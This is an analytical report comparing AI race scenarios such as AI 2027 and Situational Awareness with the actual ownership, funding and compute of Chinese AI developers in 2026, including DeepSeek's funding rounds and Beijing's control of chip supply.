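| Work | How many Chinese developers? | Who owns them? | Where is the compute? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Several, then one project from mid-2026 | Unclear after the "nationalization" | Increasingly in one secured zone | The General Secretary |
| Situational Awareness | One national effort | Not stated | Future giant clusters in China | The CCP |
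| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Not stated | Not stated | Large data centers that rivals can find | The state |
| Anthropic | 13 top labs, four of them named | Private owners | In China and rented abroad, partly on smuggled chips | Companies, under Party control |
| ChinaTalk, open and staged paths | Several rivals | Private owners | Apparently with each lab | Z.ai on the open path, regulators on the staged one |
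| ChinaTalk, closed path | One favored lab and weaker rivals | Still private owners | Much of it signed over to the favored lab | The security agencies |
| *AI 2040* | Several, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | Apparently unchanged | Licensed data centers open to inspection | Companies, up to a limit set by two governments |

The works from 2026 all have several Chinese developers, while those from 2024 and 2025 have one or leave the number open. Some of that difference is probably hindsight. When Aschenbrenner wrote, few Americans could have named a Chinese AI lab. By June 2026, according to *Red Lines* (2026), at least seven Chinese developers had highly capable systems, so an author who included only one would now have to explain what happened to the others.

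### Where the image of one project comes from

Americans were describing AI as a contest between nations well before anyone wrote these scenarios. In 2017 China's State Council, the national cabinet, set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces what followed. A defense contractor and a think tank compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave the United States behind. He spoke of Chinese companies, in the plural, but a race between countries is easier to picture if each country is a single competitor.

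Aschenbrenner supplied a more exact model, the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. In "The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the United States will have a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he expects officials to neglect AI for years and then scramble, as they did with the bomb. Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money, and American officials ignored a British finding that a bomb was feasible. The full effort didn't begin until December 1941.

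In his scenario, private companies remain part of the American project. The labs "voluntarily" merge, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's. He gives no such description of China's project, which appears as a likely "formidable AGI effort" that helps frighten Washington into acting.

The idea reached official Washington in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Its first recommendation on AGI was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for it. The proposal was less drastic than that name suggests, because the commission wanted Congress to fund long-term government contracts with leading AI and cloud companies, among others, without requiring them to merge. *America's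 Superintelligence Project* (2025) then examined how the United States could protect such an effort from spies and sabotage, again with "the CCP" as the opponent.

None of this proves where the AI Futures Project got the idea of a Chinese merger, but anyone writing about an AI race in early 2025 would have repeatedly come across the American version, and giving China a matching project was an obvious next step. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is poor in one respect, because a Chinese AGI project would start with several companies that already have paying customers, while the American government had no atomic bomb industry to take over in 1941.

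Zhang points to a Chinese precedent, "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era program for nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite, which kept some of its scientists silent for decades. In another campaign, the Third Front, the government built secret industrial cities in the remote west. Zhang argues that a frontier model would be easier to hide than a factory, because outsiders cannot tell from satellite pictures what chips a building contains or what those chips are being used for. She sees staffing as the harder problem. China's top AI researchers are a small circle who know one another, and many have worked overseas.

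The needs of fiction may have shaped these scenarios as much as history did. Readers can follow two rivals, such as the AI Futures Project's OpenBrain and DeepCent, through a long story far more easily than ten. Still, a story can focus on one developer without assuming that China has a single project. ChinaTalk's scenario centers on Z.ai but states that the real model could come from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or another lab.

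### When the simplification is fair

A scenario that gave separate roles to seven Chinese companies, their investors, several ministries and a few mayors would be hard to follow, so authors have to leave most of them out. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his group uses scenarios to find the flaws in ambitious plans. By that standard, an author can safely leave out any detail that would not change whether the plan works.

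Aschenbrenner's case for guarding American labs holds up however many companies build Chinese AI, because stolen algorithms would help China either way. His case against an early treaty also holds up, since it rests on the temptation facing governments. MAIM holds up less well, because a saboteur needs to know how many targets there are and where they are. Leaving the companies out of a scenario with a treaty like the one in *AI 2040* would hide most of the work of enforcement, so *AI 2040* was right to include them.

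A single Chinese project may still be a reasonable forecast, even though China has many developers today, because governments sometimes centralize very quickly in an emergency. Aschenbrenner's example is early 2020, when the United States went within weeks from near indifference about Covid to shutting down and spending more than 10 percent of its yearly output. A frightening AI incident might lead Beijing to centralize as quickly. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argued that the American companies could not stay private either, because any government worried enough about superintelligence to make a deal with its main rival would hardly leave the technology in private hands.

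*USG Role in Advanced AI Development* estimates the chance that a project led by the US government will build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy first looked at who had developed comparable inventions in the past, including the computer and the atomic bomb. Their average estimate was 34 percent.

Beijing has more ways to put pressure on a company than Washington does, so the figure for China might be higher. Two ChinaTalk writers give a reason it might be lower: private labs produced China's best models, and after the government's earlier crackdown on technology companies, its leaders may doubt that the state could do as well. Forecasts of this kind also have a poor record. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed Aschenbrenner's predictions and found the ones about computing and energy more convincing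 than the ones about political coalitions.

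## Who owns and funds China's leading AI companies

In *AI 2027*, China's AI companies merge and no one consults their owners. The actual owners in late 2026 are mostly founders, employees, other technology companies and stock market investors. State-linked investors have put money into several of the eight leading developers, but there is no sign that the state owns a majority of any of them.

| Developer | Founder or parent | Main owners | Known state money | Listing | Main source of revenue |
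|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Liang, with about two-thirds | Just under 5%, nearly all without votes | None yet; preparing one in Shanghai | Fees for the use of its models |
| Alibaba | Jack Ma and cofounders | Stock market investors | No large stake in the parent company | New York and Hong Kong | Online shopping, cloud computing |
| ByteDance | Zhang Yiming | International investors, Zhang, employees | 1% of a Chinese subsidiary | None as of mid-2026 | Advertising and shopping on its video apps |
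| Tencent | Ma Huateng and cofounders | Stock market investors, the largest being the Dutch company Prosus | No large stake in the parent company | Hong Kong | Games, advertising, payments |
| Zhipu | Researchers from Tsinghua University | Founders, venture funds, technology companies | Stakes belonging to several cities' funds | Hong Kong; mainland listing planned as of June 2026 | Installing models for companies and public bodies, usage fees |
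| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | Founders, Alibaba, Tencent, venture funds | Unclear | None as of mid-2026 | Subscriptions and usage fees for its Kimi models |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | Founders, Alibaba, Tencent, venture funds | No large stake known | Hong Kong | Consumer apps, many of whose users are abroad |
| Huawei | Ren Zhengfei | Employees, through a union committee | Government grants; no known state shareholder | None | Telecom equipment, phones, cloud services, chips |

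Huawei is the hardest to classify. Its employees hold their shares through a trade union committee, and Chinese trade unions belong to a federation that the Party leads. Some scholars therefore argue that Huawei is closer to state ownership than it looks, which Huawei denies.

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei can pay for AI out of older and larger businesses. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have no such business and need outside money, but they are no longer small. In mid-June 2026, Zhipu was worth $95 billion on the stock market and MiniMax $17.7 billion, while investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion and DeepSeek at about $59 billion, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

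Some of the companies also own stakes in their rivals. Alibaba and Tencent, which train their own models, have both invested in Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. Tencent is also DeepSeek's largest outside investor. These stakes give the companies some reason to cooperate, but so far they have kept releasing competing models.

### How DeepSeek went from one owner to dozens

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that uses computer models to trade shares. High-Flyer bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own research before the United States restricted their export in 2022. In 2023 its cofounder, Liang Wenfeng, moved the more ambitious AI research into a separate company, DeepSeek. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, High-Flyer paid for everything, and DeepSeek took no outside venture capital until 2026. So R1, the model *AI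 2027* used to estimate how far its fictional DeepCent lagged behind the Americans, came from a company with very few shareholders and no state ownership.

DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed in June 2026 and raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). Jiang reported that the largest investor was Liang, who put in around 20 billion yuan of his own money. Earlier speculation was that a large state semiconductor fund would lead the round. TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists 10 billion yuan from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, and 3 billion each from the online retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and the investment firm IDG Capital. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a central government fund, put in 1 billion.

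These amounts come from unnamed sources, but the public company register supports them. Most outside investors in the first round put their money into a partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which bought a stake in DeepSeek. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the register, gives each investor's share of the partnership. Tencent had just over 33 percent, CATL and a related fund nearly 17 percent, and JD.com, NetEase and IDG about 10 percent each. If the partnership held 30 billion yuan, which is the whole round minus what Liang and the state fund contributed, those shares come to almost exactly the reported amounts.

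Talks on a second round began within weeks, but in July Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek had paused them, partly because Liang was frustrated that his remarks to investors had become public. Fortune put the original target at "at least 10 billion yuan", while *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, put it at 50 billion. By the end of October, DeepSeek had raised far more than either amount.

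DeepSeek raised about $16 billion in October 2026, according to details obtained by The Information in *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, puts the round at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. Other reports give a range of 100 to 105.5 billion yuan, which is why some put the round at $15 billion and others at $16 billion. DeepSeek registered its new shareholders on November 17 but had still not published the amounts three days later, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

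The register again provides a rough check, since it shows that the new shares make up 17.4 percent of the enlarged company. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, or about $92 billion, they would be worth 107 billion yuan, within 2 percent of the reported figure.

Tencent and CATL were again the largest investors, with about 10 billion yuan each. The phone maker Vivo, the delivery company Meituan, the carmaker Geely, the social network Xiaohongshu and many venture funds also joined. State-linked investors supplied about 27 percent of the round, compared with 2 percent of the first. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life, the investment bank CICC, the broker CITIC Securities and the national AI fund. Across both rounds, state-linked investors supplied about 19 percent and technology companies 42 percent.

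### How Liang kept control

All but one of DeepSeek's first-round investors gave up voting rights, although an investor putting up 10 billion yuan would normally expect votes and perhaps a board seat. According to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, they also had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages and stay in for five years. The exception was the national AI fund, which bought its shares directly, kept its votes and may sell when it likes.

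The second round used another partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, whose investors also have no votes, 郑 (2026) reported for a Hangzhou news site in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. In a partnership of this kind, one partner manages and the rest supply money. The managing partner of both partnerships is a small company that is 99 percent owned by Liang, who therefore casts the votes that come with Tencent's and China Mobile's money.

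DeepSeek's registered shareholders after November 17 appear in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026), a Sichuan news report:

| Registered shareholder | Share of DeepSeek | Whose money it is | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Mostly Liang's | Apparently Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang's | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 17.27% | Second-round investors' | Liang, through the managing partner |
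| Hangzhou Chengli | 7.04% | First-round investors' | Liang, through the managing partner |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | The central government fund's | The fund |

*DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts Liang's direct and indirect ownership at about 67.4 percent. That would mean he owns roughly 84 percent of Ningbo Cheng'en, so he very probably directs its votes. If he does, he controls every vote in DeepSeek except the state fund's 0.39 percent. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for a merger, so on paper nobody could merge DeepSeek into another company without Liang's agreement.

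Identified state-linked investors own about 4.7 percent of DeepSeek in total. The 27 percent figure is their share of one fundraising round, which sold only about a sixth of the company. The state-linked investors named above own about a quarter of Hangzhou Chengyan, which gives them an indirect stake in DeepSeek of about 4.3 percent. The national AI fund's direct stake accounts for the rest. The true total could be somewhat higher because some of the private funds in the deal may also manage state money.

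Liang could insist on these terms because more investors wanted shares than he would accept. According to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, DeepSeek screened the people behind the funds and turned at least one away. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told there was nothing to negotiate, and they received little information about the company. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules did not let it join such a structure. Many others told the paper that supporting Chinese AI was one of their reasons for investing, which may help explain why they accepted so little in return.

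DeepSeek's current control arrangements may not last. It has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, one of its new shareholders, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. According to 刘, it plans to file by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. Listing would require DeepSeek to publish its accounts and get approval from state regulators.

### Zhipu and Alibaba

Zhipu has been close to public institutions from the start. Researchers at Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, founded it in 2019, and local governments have been among its most willing investors. In March 2025 alone, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu committed about 1.8 billion yuan to it. Much of its income has come from installing models on customers' own computers, which suits state-owned companies and government offices because it keeps their data in-house.

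A city that has invested in Zhipu may also buy from it, and city officials will want local benefits in return for the investment, such as an office and jobs. Zhipu therefore has more reason than DeepSeek to keep local governments happy. But the cities that have invested in it compete with one another. Hangzhou gains little if Zhipu puts its next office in Chengdu, and neither city could direct the company unless its founders and many private shareholders agreed.

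Zhipu can now also raise money on the stock market. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by June it was planning to spend the proceeds of a mainland listing on developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). At its market value of $95 billion, it could raise more by selling 1 percent of its shares than the three cities together provided in March 2025. The cities' early money may have been important to its survival, but Zhipu now depends on them less.

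Alibaba funds its AI work from what it earns by selling goods online and renting out computers, and has not needed money from cities or venture funds. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company planned to spend more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in two funding rounds within half a year in 2026, more than Alibaba planned to spend in a whole year. But Alibaba can spend that much again the following year without raising money from anyone, as long as its shoppers keep buying.

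Both companies have little money by American standards. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Chan told the committee that Chinese startups were short of capital as well as chips. DeepSeek's second funding round eased its shortage of capital, and the round's size partly reflected the shortage of chips. The Information's sources said DeepSeek doubled its target partway through because the prices of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and because it feared the AI boom might end.

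Alibaba's shareholders can sell if they dislike how it spends its money. Many of them are foreign, so a government order to give away its AI research would quickly lower the share price. Such losses would make a takeover expensive, but the Chinese government has been willing to impose them before. Its crackdown on technology companies, which began in late 2020, wiped out a large part of Alibaba's market value.

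### How state money reaches the companies

State money comes from many institutions with separate budgets. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes layers of national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds.

National funds carry out the central government's priorities. The national AI fund has put about 2 billion yuan into DeepSeek over the two rounds, a tenth of what Tencent has invested. A newer national venture capital fund is much bigger, at $138 billion by Chan's account, but it is a guidance fund, so it mostly supplies money to other funds and sets the general direction of their investments. Robotics is one of its main targets, so language model companies will presumably get only part of the money.

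Cities and provinces use their investment funds to compete for companies, so they often expect a company that takes their money to open an office in the area. This can be a nuisance for the company, but it also lets a founder use one city's offer to seek better terms from another.

State-owned companies support AI developers as investors and as customers. China Mobile put about 8 billion yuan into DeepSeek's second round, eight times as much as the national AI fund did. It has a commercial motive for investing, because it sells cloud services and mobile plans that could include DeepSeek's models. When a state-owned bank or power company buys AI software, the purchase does not appear in a list of shareholders, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether the customer chose the product on its merits or because someone higher up suggested it.

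Governments also subsidize computing. Some cities give startups vouchers for cheaper computer time, and state-built data centers rent out capacity below its full cost. For a company whose largest expense is computing, these discounts can be worth as much as an investment, but they don't give the government any shares.

Finally, state money can reach a company through a fund that looks private. The investment firm Monolith invested 7.5 billion yuan in DeepSeek's second round. According to 杨, one of its funds for the deal had 13 listed companies among its backers, including a chain of bubble tea shops and the gold producer Zijin Mining. Zijin's largest shareholder is a company owned by a county government in Fujian province. Whether the county has a stake in DeepSeek depends on how many layers of ownership one counts.

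### What the 90 percent figure measures

State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to China's private equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to data from the Chinese provider Zerone, reported by Chen. Private equity here includes venture capital, so the figure covers much of the money that startups normally depend on.

Committed capital is money that investors have promised to funds, which collect it later and then invest it. The figure therefore describes who finances the funds. It does not mean that the state owns 90 percent of China's startups, since the funds buy only part of each company and founders and employees usually keep large stakes. The figure also excludes what Alibaba spends from its own profits and what Zhipu raises on the stock market.

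The state's share can also rise without any increase in state funding. Suppose the state commits 79 billion yuan in one year and private investors commit 21 billion. If private investors later cut their commitments to 8 billion and the state's stay the same, the state's share rises from 79 to 91 percent. Chen describes Western venture capital and private Chinese wealth as retreating while the government expands its role, so something like this has probably happened in part.

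Unlike the average startup, the leading AI developers still have rich private companies competing to invest in them. State-linked investors supplied 19 percent of the money DeepSeek raised, compared with 90 percent in the market as a whole. A less famous laboratory that had attracted no interest from Tencent or CATL would probably find that most of its potential investors were government funds. State money may therefore affect which new competitors appear more than it affects what the present leaders do.

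### What a stake does and doesn't show

The state-backed companies China Mobile and China Life will profit from their shares in DeepSeek if it does well, but they cannot vote to replace Liang, choose what he trains or make him share it with Zhipu. Many accounts of Chinese AI nevertheless treat any state shareholding as a form of state control. In May 2026, before DeepSeek's first round closed, Fortune (2026) described large Chinese AI financings as bets on national champions, with money from government entities and state-backed corporations. This description only partly fits DeepSeek's second round.

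Some stakes give the state influence. A city fund with a third of a company, a board seat and a veto over new share sales could shape the company's plans. So could a small investor, if the founder needs its help to survive the next year. The size of a stake matters less than the rights attached to it and the founder's other options. The national AI fund that invested in DeepSeek has unusually good rights for an outside investor, which suggests that Liang saw a reason to make an exception for the central government. However, the fund has only 0.39 percent of the votes, so other shareholders can outvote it on everything.

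A company with a private founder is not necessarily independent of the state either. Fortune reported that in late April 2026 China's top economic planning body quietly told Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun, a Shanghai AI developer, not to accept American money in funding rounds without government clearance. Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, had alarmed Beijing and reportedly prompted the instruction. The planning body did not need to own shares in the three companies to do this. Officials can also steer private companies through regulation, Party committees and small special stakes called golden shares.

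Such an order can also change who owns the industry. A startup that can't take American money has to raise more at home, where state-affiliated investors supply most of the capital in private equity funds. Over several funding rounds, it could become partly state-owned even if no official set out to buy it. Liang avoided this with 20 billion yuan of his own and Tencent's support, which few other founders could do.

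### How the table would look after a merger

Even if the merger in *AI 2027* had begun on schedule, the ownership table for December 2026 might look much the same. By then, the companies in the story have been sharing information for about half a year and are moving toward pooling their data and compute, but nobody has bought them. Liang could still own two-thirds of DeepSeek and Alibaba could still trade in New York while the two companies shared their research with each other.

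Funding would probably look different if the story were accurate. In the story, the state sends more than 80 percent of the country's new chips to one site for DeepCent's use. A company in that position would have little reason to raise 105.5 billion yuan because Nvidia's chips were getting more expensive. Tencent and CATL put in another 20 billion yuan for shares whose value depends on DeepSeek earning money from its own models. They are unlikely to have accepted these terms if they expected the government to hand those models to DeepSeek's competitors.

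By the middle of 2027, when the fictional merger is largely complete, the central government would own the new collective, which would be unlisted and presumably funded mainly from the state budget. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei would still sell groceries, games, advertising and phones, but without their best researchers. Moonshot and MiniMax would have little left to sell. MiniMax and Zhipu, which are listed in Hong Kong, would have to tell their shareholders that they had lost the core of their business.

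Ownership records would show a buyout almost immediately, but they might not show the early stages of a compulsory partnership like the one in *AI 2027*. Officials could decide which companies got chips while the companies kept their owners, names and stock market listings.

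## Who controls China's computing power

In June 2026, Chinese officials appeared to be planning for a large supply of chips that they could allocate to companies. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026), the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on linked data centers across the country. Two state-owned companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, would run most of them.

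Planners also want Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, to provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, according to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026). They want the sites connected into one grid by 2028. Most of the money would come from government debt, and the rest from state funds, bank loans and private capital. All of this comes from unnamed sources, who warned that details could change.

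### How large the plan is

Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, dismissed the story a day later in *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). In January 2025 the NDRC and two other agencies had issued guidelines for national data infrastructure, and officials at the launch projected total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years. The matching sums suggest that Bloomberg's sources were describing a later stage of the same program. The two figures may not cover exactly the same spending, because a projection of total investment would normally include private spending, while the June figure excludes spending by Alibaba and Tencent.

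Trivium also called the sum "peanuts". Spread evenly, it comes to about $59 billion a year. By Tom's Hardware's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion in 2025, seven times as much. Chinese data centers are cheaper to build, so the gap in what the money buys is somewhat smaller.

China's private companies spend nearly as much as the state plans to. In addition to Alibaba's $18 billion a year, ByteDance planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026, the Financial Times reported in late 2025, and Tencent's capital spending was about $11 billion in 2024, according to its accounts. Together that is $52 billion a year, although the figures cover different years and include some spending on things other than AI. Adding the state's plan brings the total to roughly $110 billion, a little over a quarter of what the four American companies spent in 2025.

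The plan looks bigger next to China's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion and has 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $59 billion would pay for about 750,000 H100-equivalents a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 in 2026 for all its customers. Some of the 2 trillion yuan will go to cables and ordinary servers, but spending even half of it on AI data centers would require a large part of Huawei's output. The plan could therefore leave China's private developers short of chips, even though it is small by American standards.

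### What linking data centers does

Officials call the linked system the National Unified Computing Power Network. Most of China's computing customers are in the big eastern cities, but land and electricity are cheaper in the north and west. Since 2022 a government program called "East Data, West Computing" has encouraged companies to build computing capacity in places such as Inner Mongolia and Guizhou. Some of that capacity is unused. In the district around Huawei's Horinger site, about a quarter of the server racks are empty.

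A shared network should help fill them. Suppose a hospital in Shanghai wants software to read a million old scans. It submits the job to the network, whose scheduling program finds idle chips in Inner Mongolia, sends the scans there and returns the results. A carmaker's job might go to Guizhou at the same time. The two jobs are independent, so the sites can be far apart and use different kinds of chip.

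Training a large model is a single job split across many chips, about 25,000 for GPT-4 according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Each chip does part of the calculation, then all of them must exchange results before any can start the next step. This repeats many thousands of times. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle, which is why developers put them close together and Huawei sells systems that wire 384 chips into one unit. A cable between Inner Mongolia and Guizhou carries far less data than the wiring inside such a unit, so linking ten medium-sized data centers does not produce the equivalent of one large one.

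Some parts of an AI project, such as generating training data, spread well over several sites, and a national network would suit the way the merging companies in *AI 2027* divide their work. The government also now lacks a large stock of AI chips owned by companies whose chief executives it appoints, and the network would provide one. In an emergency, officials could order China Mobile to remove other customers from its machines and give all the machines to one developer. But neither Bloomberg nor The Next Web mentions a favored developer, and a network built to serve one developer would not need to reach hospitals and carmakers.

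### The biggest real site and the fictional one

Horinger is the closest thing to the CDZ that outsiders have examined in detail. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were running there by November 2026. Based on Huawei's disclosures, they count a 910C as about 0.76 of an H100, which gives a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

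SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as many as Horinger. With 2 million H100-equivalents in February 2027, the CDZ would have nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2 and 25 times Horinger's current capacity. By August 2027, it would have about 60 times Horinger's current capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger, the real site, to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

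Huawei has also spread its chips widely. Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger had about 11 percent of all existing 910C chips by August 2026, whereas the CDZ gets more than 80 percent of new chips from the start. They searched China's main data center regions and found two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei runs one, at Wuhu, and the data center company VNET runs the other, at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger but most likely rents them to many users.

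A search like this could miss a disguised site, but it could hardly miss one as large as the CDZ, because the chips would need a source. Even if the government had secretly collected every 910B and 910C chip that Huawei had sold by March 2026, it would have about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, less than half of what the CDZ has in February 2027.

Horinger still matters. It probably has about ten times the combined speed of the chips that trained GPT-4, which were older and weaker than H100s. A Chinese developer with the whole site to itself could train a serious model there.

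### China's share of the world's compute

*AI 2027* gives China 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, or 12 percent of the world total. Earlier that year, ChinaTalk added up what Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made and rented, and estimated the real supply at 2.8 million, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The 2.8 million was about 14 percent of the world's compute at the time.

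| Source of the compute | H100-equivalents | Who has the chips | Who can cut off the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | Foreign cloud companies and Chinese companies' overseas sites | Mainly Washington |
| Made in China | 904,000 | Tech companies, Huawei's own sites, state telecom companies, local computing centers | Huawei and other chip designers, SMIC, Beijing |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | Probably mostly the big internet companies | Washington and Beijing |
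| Smuggled | 452,000 | Largely unknown | Washington, if it catches the smugglers |

The scenario's 3 million is less accurate than it seems, because it includes no machines rented in other countries, and these make up over a third of ChinaTalk's total. Beijing could not move the rented machines to a secured zone. Without them, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world's compute. China had added more chips by mid-2026, so the scenario's error was probably smaller than the gap between 3 million and 1.8 million.

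A Chinese official's figure supports the same conclusion. In a government speech found by a ChinaTalk reader, the official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit calculations, as is usual in official Chinese statistics, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

Smuggling is the most likely source of a large error. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Even at a generous 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that would be a million H100-equivalents, over twice ChinaTalk's estimate, and would bring the total inside China to about 2.4 million. They track chips with a commercial model and sell its details to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the number.

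Whatever China's share was in early 2026, it has probably been falling since. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents during 2026, compared with Huawei's 880,000. Nvidia's figure alone is more than the 20 million that ChinaTalk used for the whole world's stock. The compute supplement to *AI 2027* had China's share staying at around 13 percent through 2027, but China would now have to smuggle, import or rent far more computing power for that to happen.

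### Who gets Nvidia's chips

The US and Chinese governments both decide which Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200, a chip that is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing then decides how many chips may enter the mainland. It grants import licenses case by case, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

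Few chips have passed both governments' checks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August 2026, though Washington would have let each buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers would not lose customers. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that the government was allowing some purchases to ease a temporary shortage of training chips but still aimed for self-sufficiency.

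In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Together they have the capacity of more than seven Horingers, or about two-thirds of the capacity Huawei will produce in 2026. The supply may not last, since Nvidia said that month it had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no plans to resume.

Turning away those 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with a crash program to build AGI. The General Secretary in *AI 2027* believes that a race is on and gathers every chip he can. If China's real leaders believed the same, they would probably let the shipment in. A government that expects to compete with America for ten or twenty years could reasonably refuse the chips, because Huawei needs customers now to make better chips later. Beijing's restraint is therefore better evidence about how soon it expects AGI than about whether it would ever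 centralize.

More tellingly, Beijing divided the chips it did admit among several companies. ByteDance and Tencent got about the same number, and several other internet companies later got about 10,000 each. Washington's list of approved buyers limited the choice to ten companies, but Beijing could still have sent the whole allowance to one of them.

Demand for Nvidia chips reaches well beyond those ten companies. Reuters examined more than 150 documents, including procurement notices and contracts, and found Chinese computing projects worth over 23 billion yuan designed around restricted Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026) lists local government ventures, universities and regional computing centers among the buyers. The total includes planned projects and the cost of buildings, and the documents do not show how the chips would get to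 China. Even so, some local governments were planning around American chips while the central government was urging everyone to buy Chinese ones.

### Who gets Huawei's chips

Huawei has more Chinese customers than it can supply. In September 2026 it put off selling its AI chips abroad for that reason, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). An analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) said that SMIC, which manufactures the chips, was running at 98 percent of capacity in November, and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the newest chips.

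Memory supply, as well as SMIC's factories, limits China's output of AI chips. Each advanced AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory circuits beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Huawei has been using a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

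With supply this tight, whoever decides which customers get Huawei's chips first has considerable power over Chinese AI. Formally, Huawei decides. It is a private company that also trains its own models and rents out its own data centers, and it has not publicly explained how it ranks its customers. Officials may well have a say, because Huawei depends heavily on government support, and the national network's purchases would give them a direct claim on its chips.

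The chips produced so far have gone to many buyers. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats this claim as needing verification. If the claim is roughly true, a food delivery company obtained a cluster that a national AGI project would have wanted.

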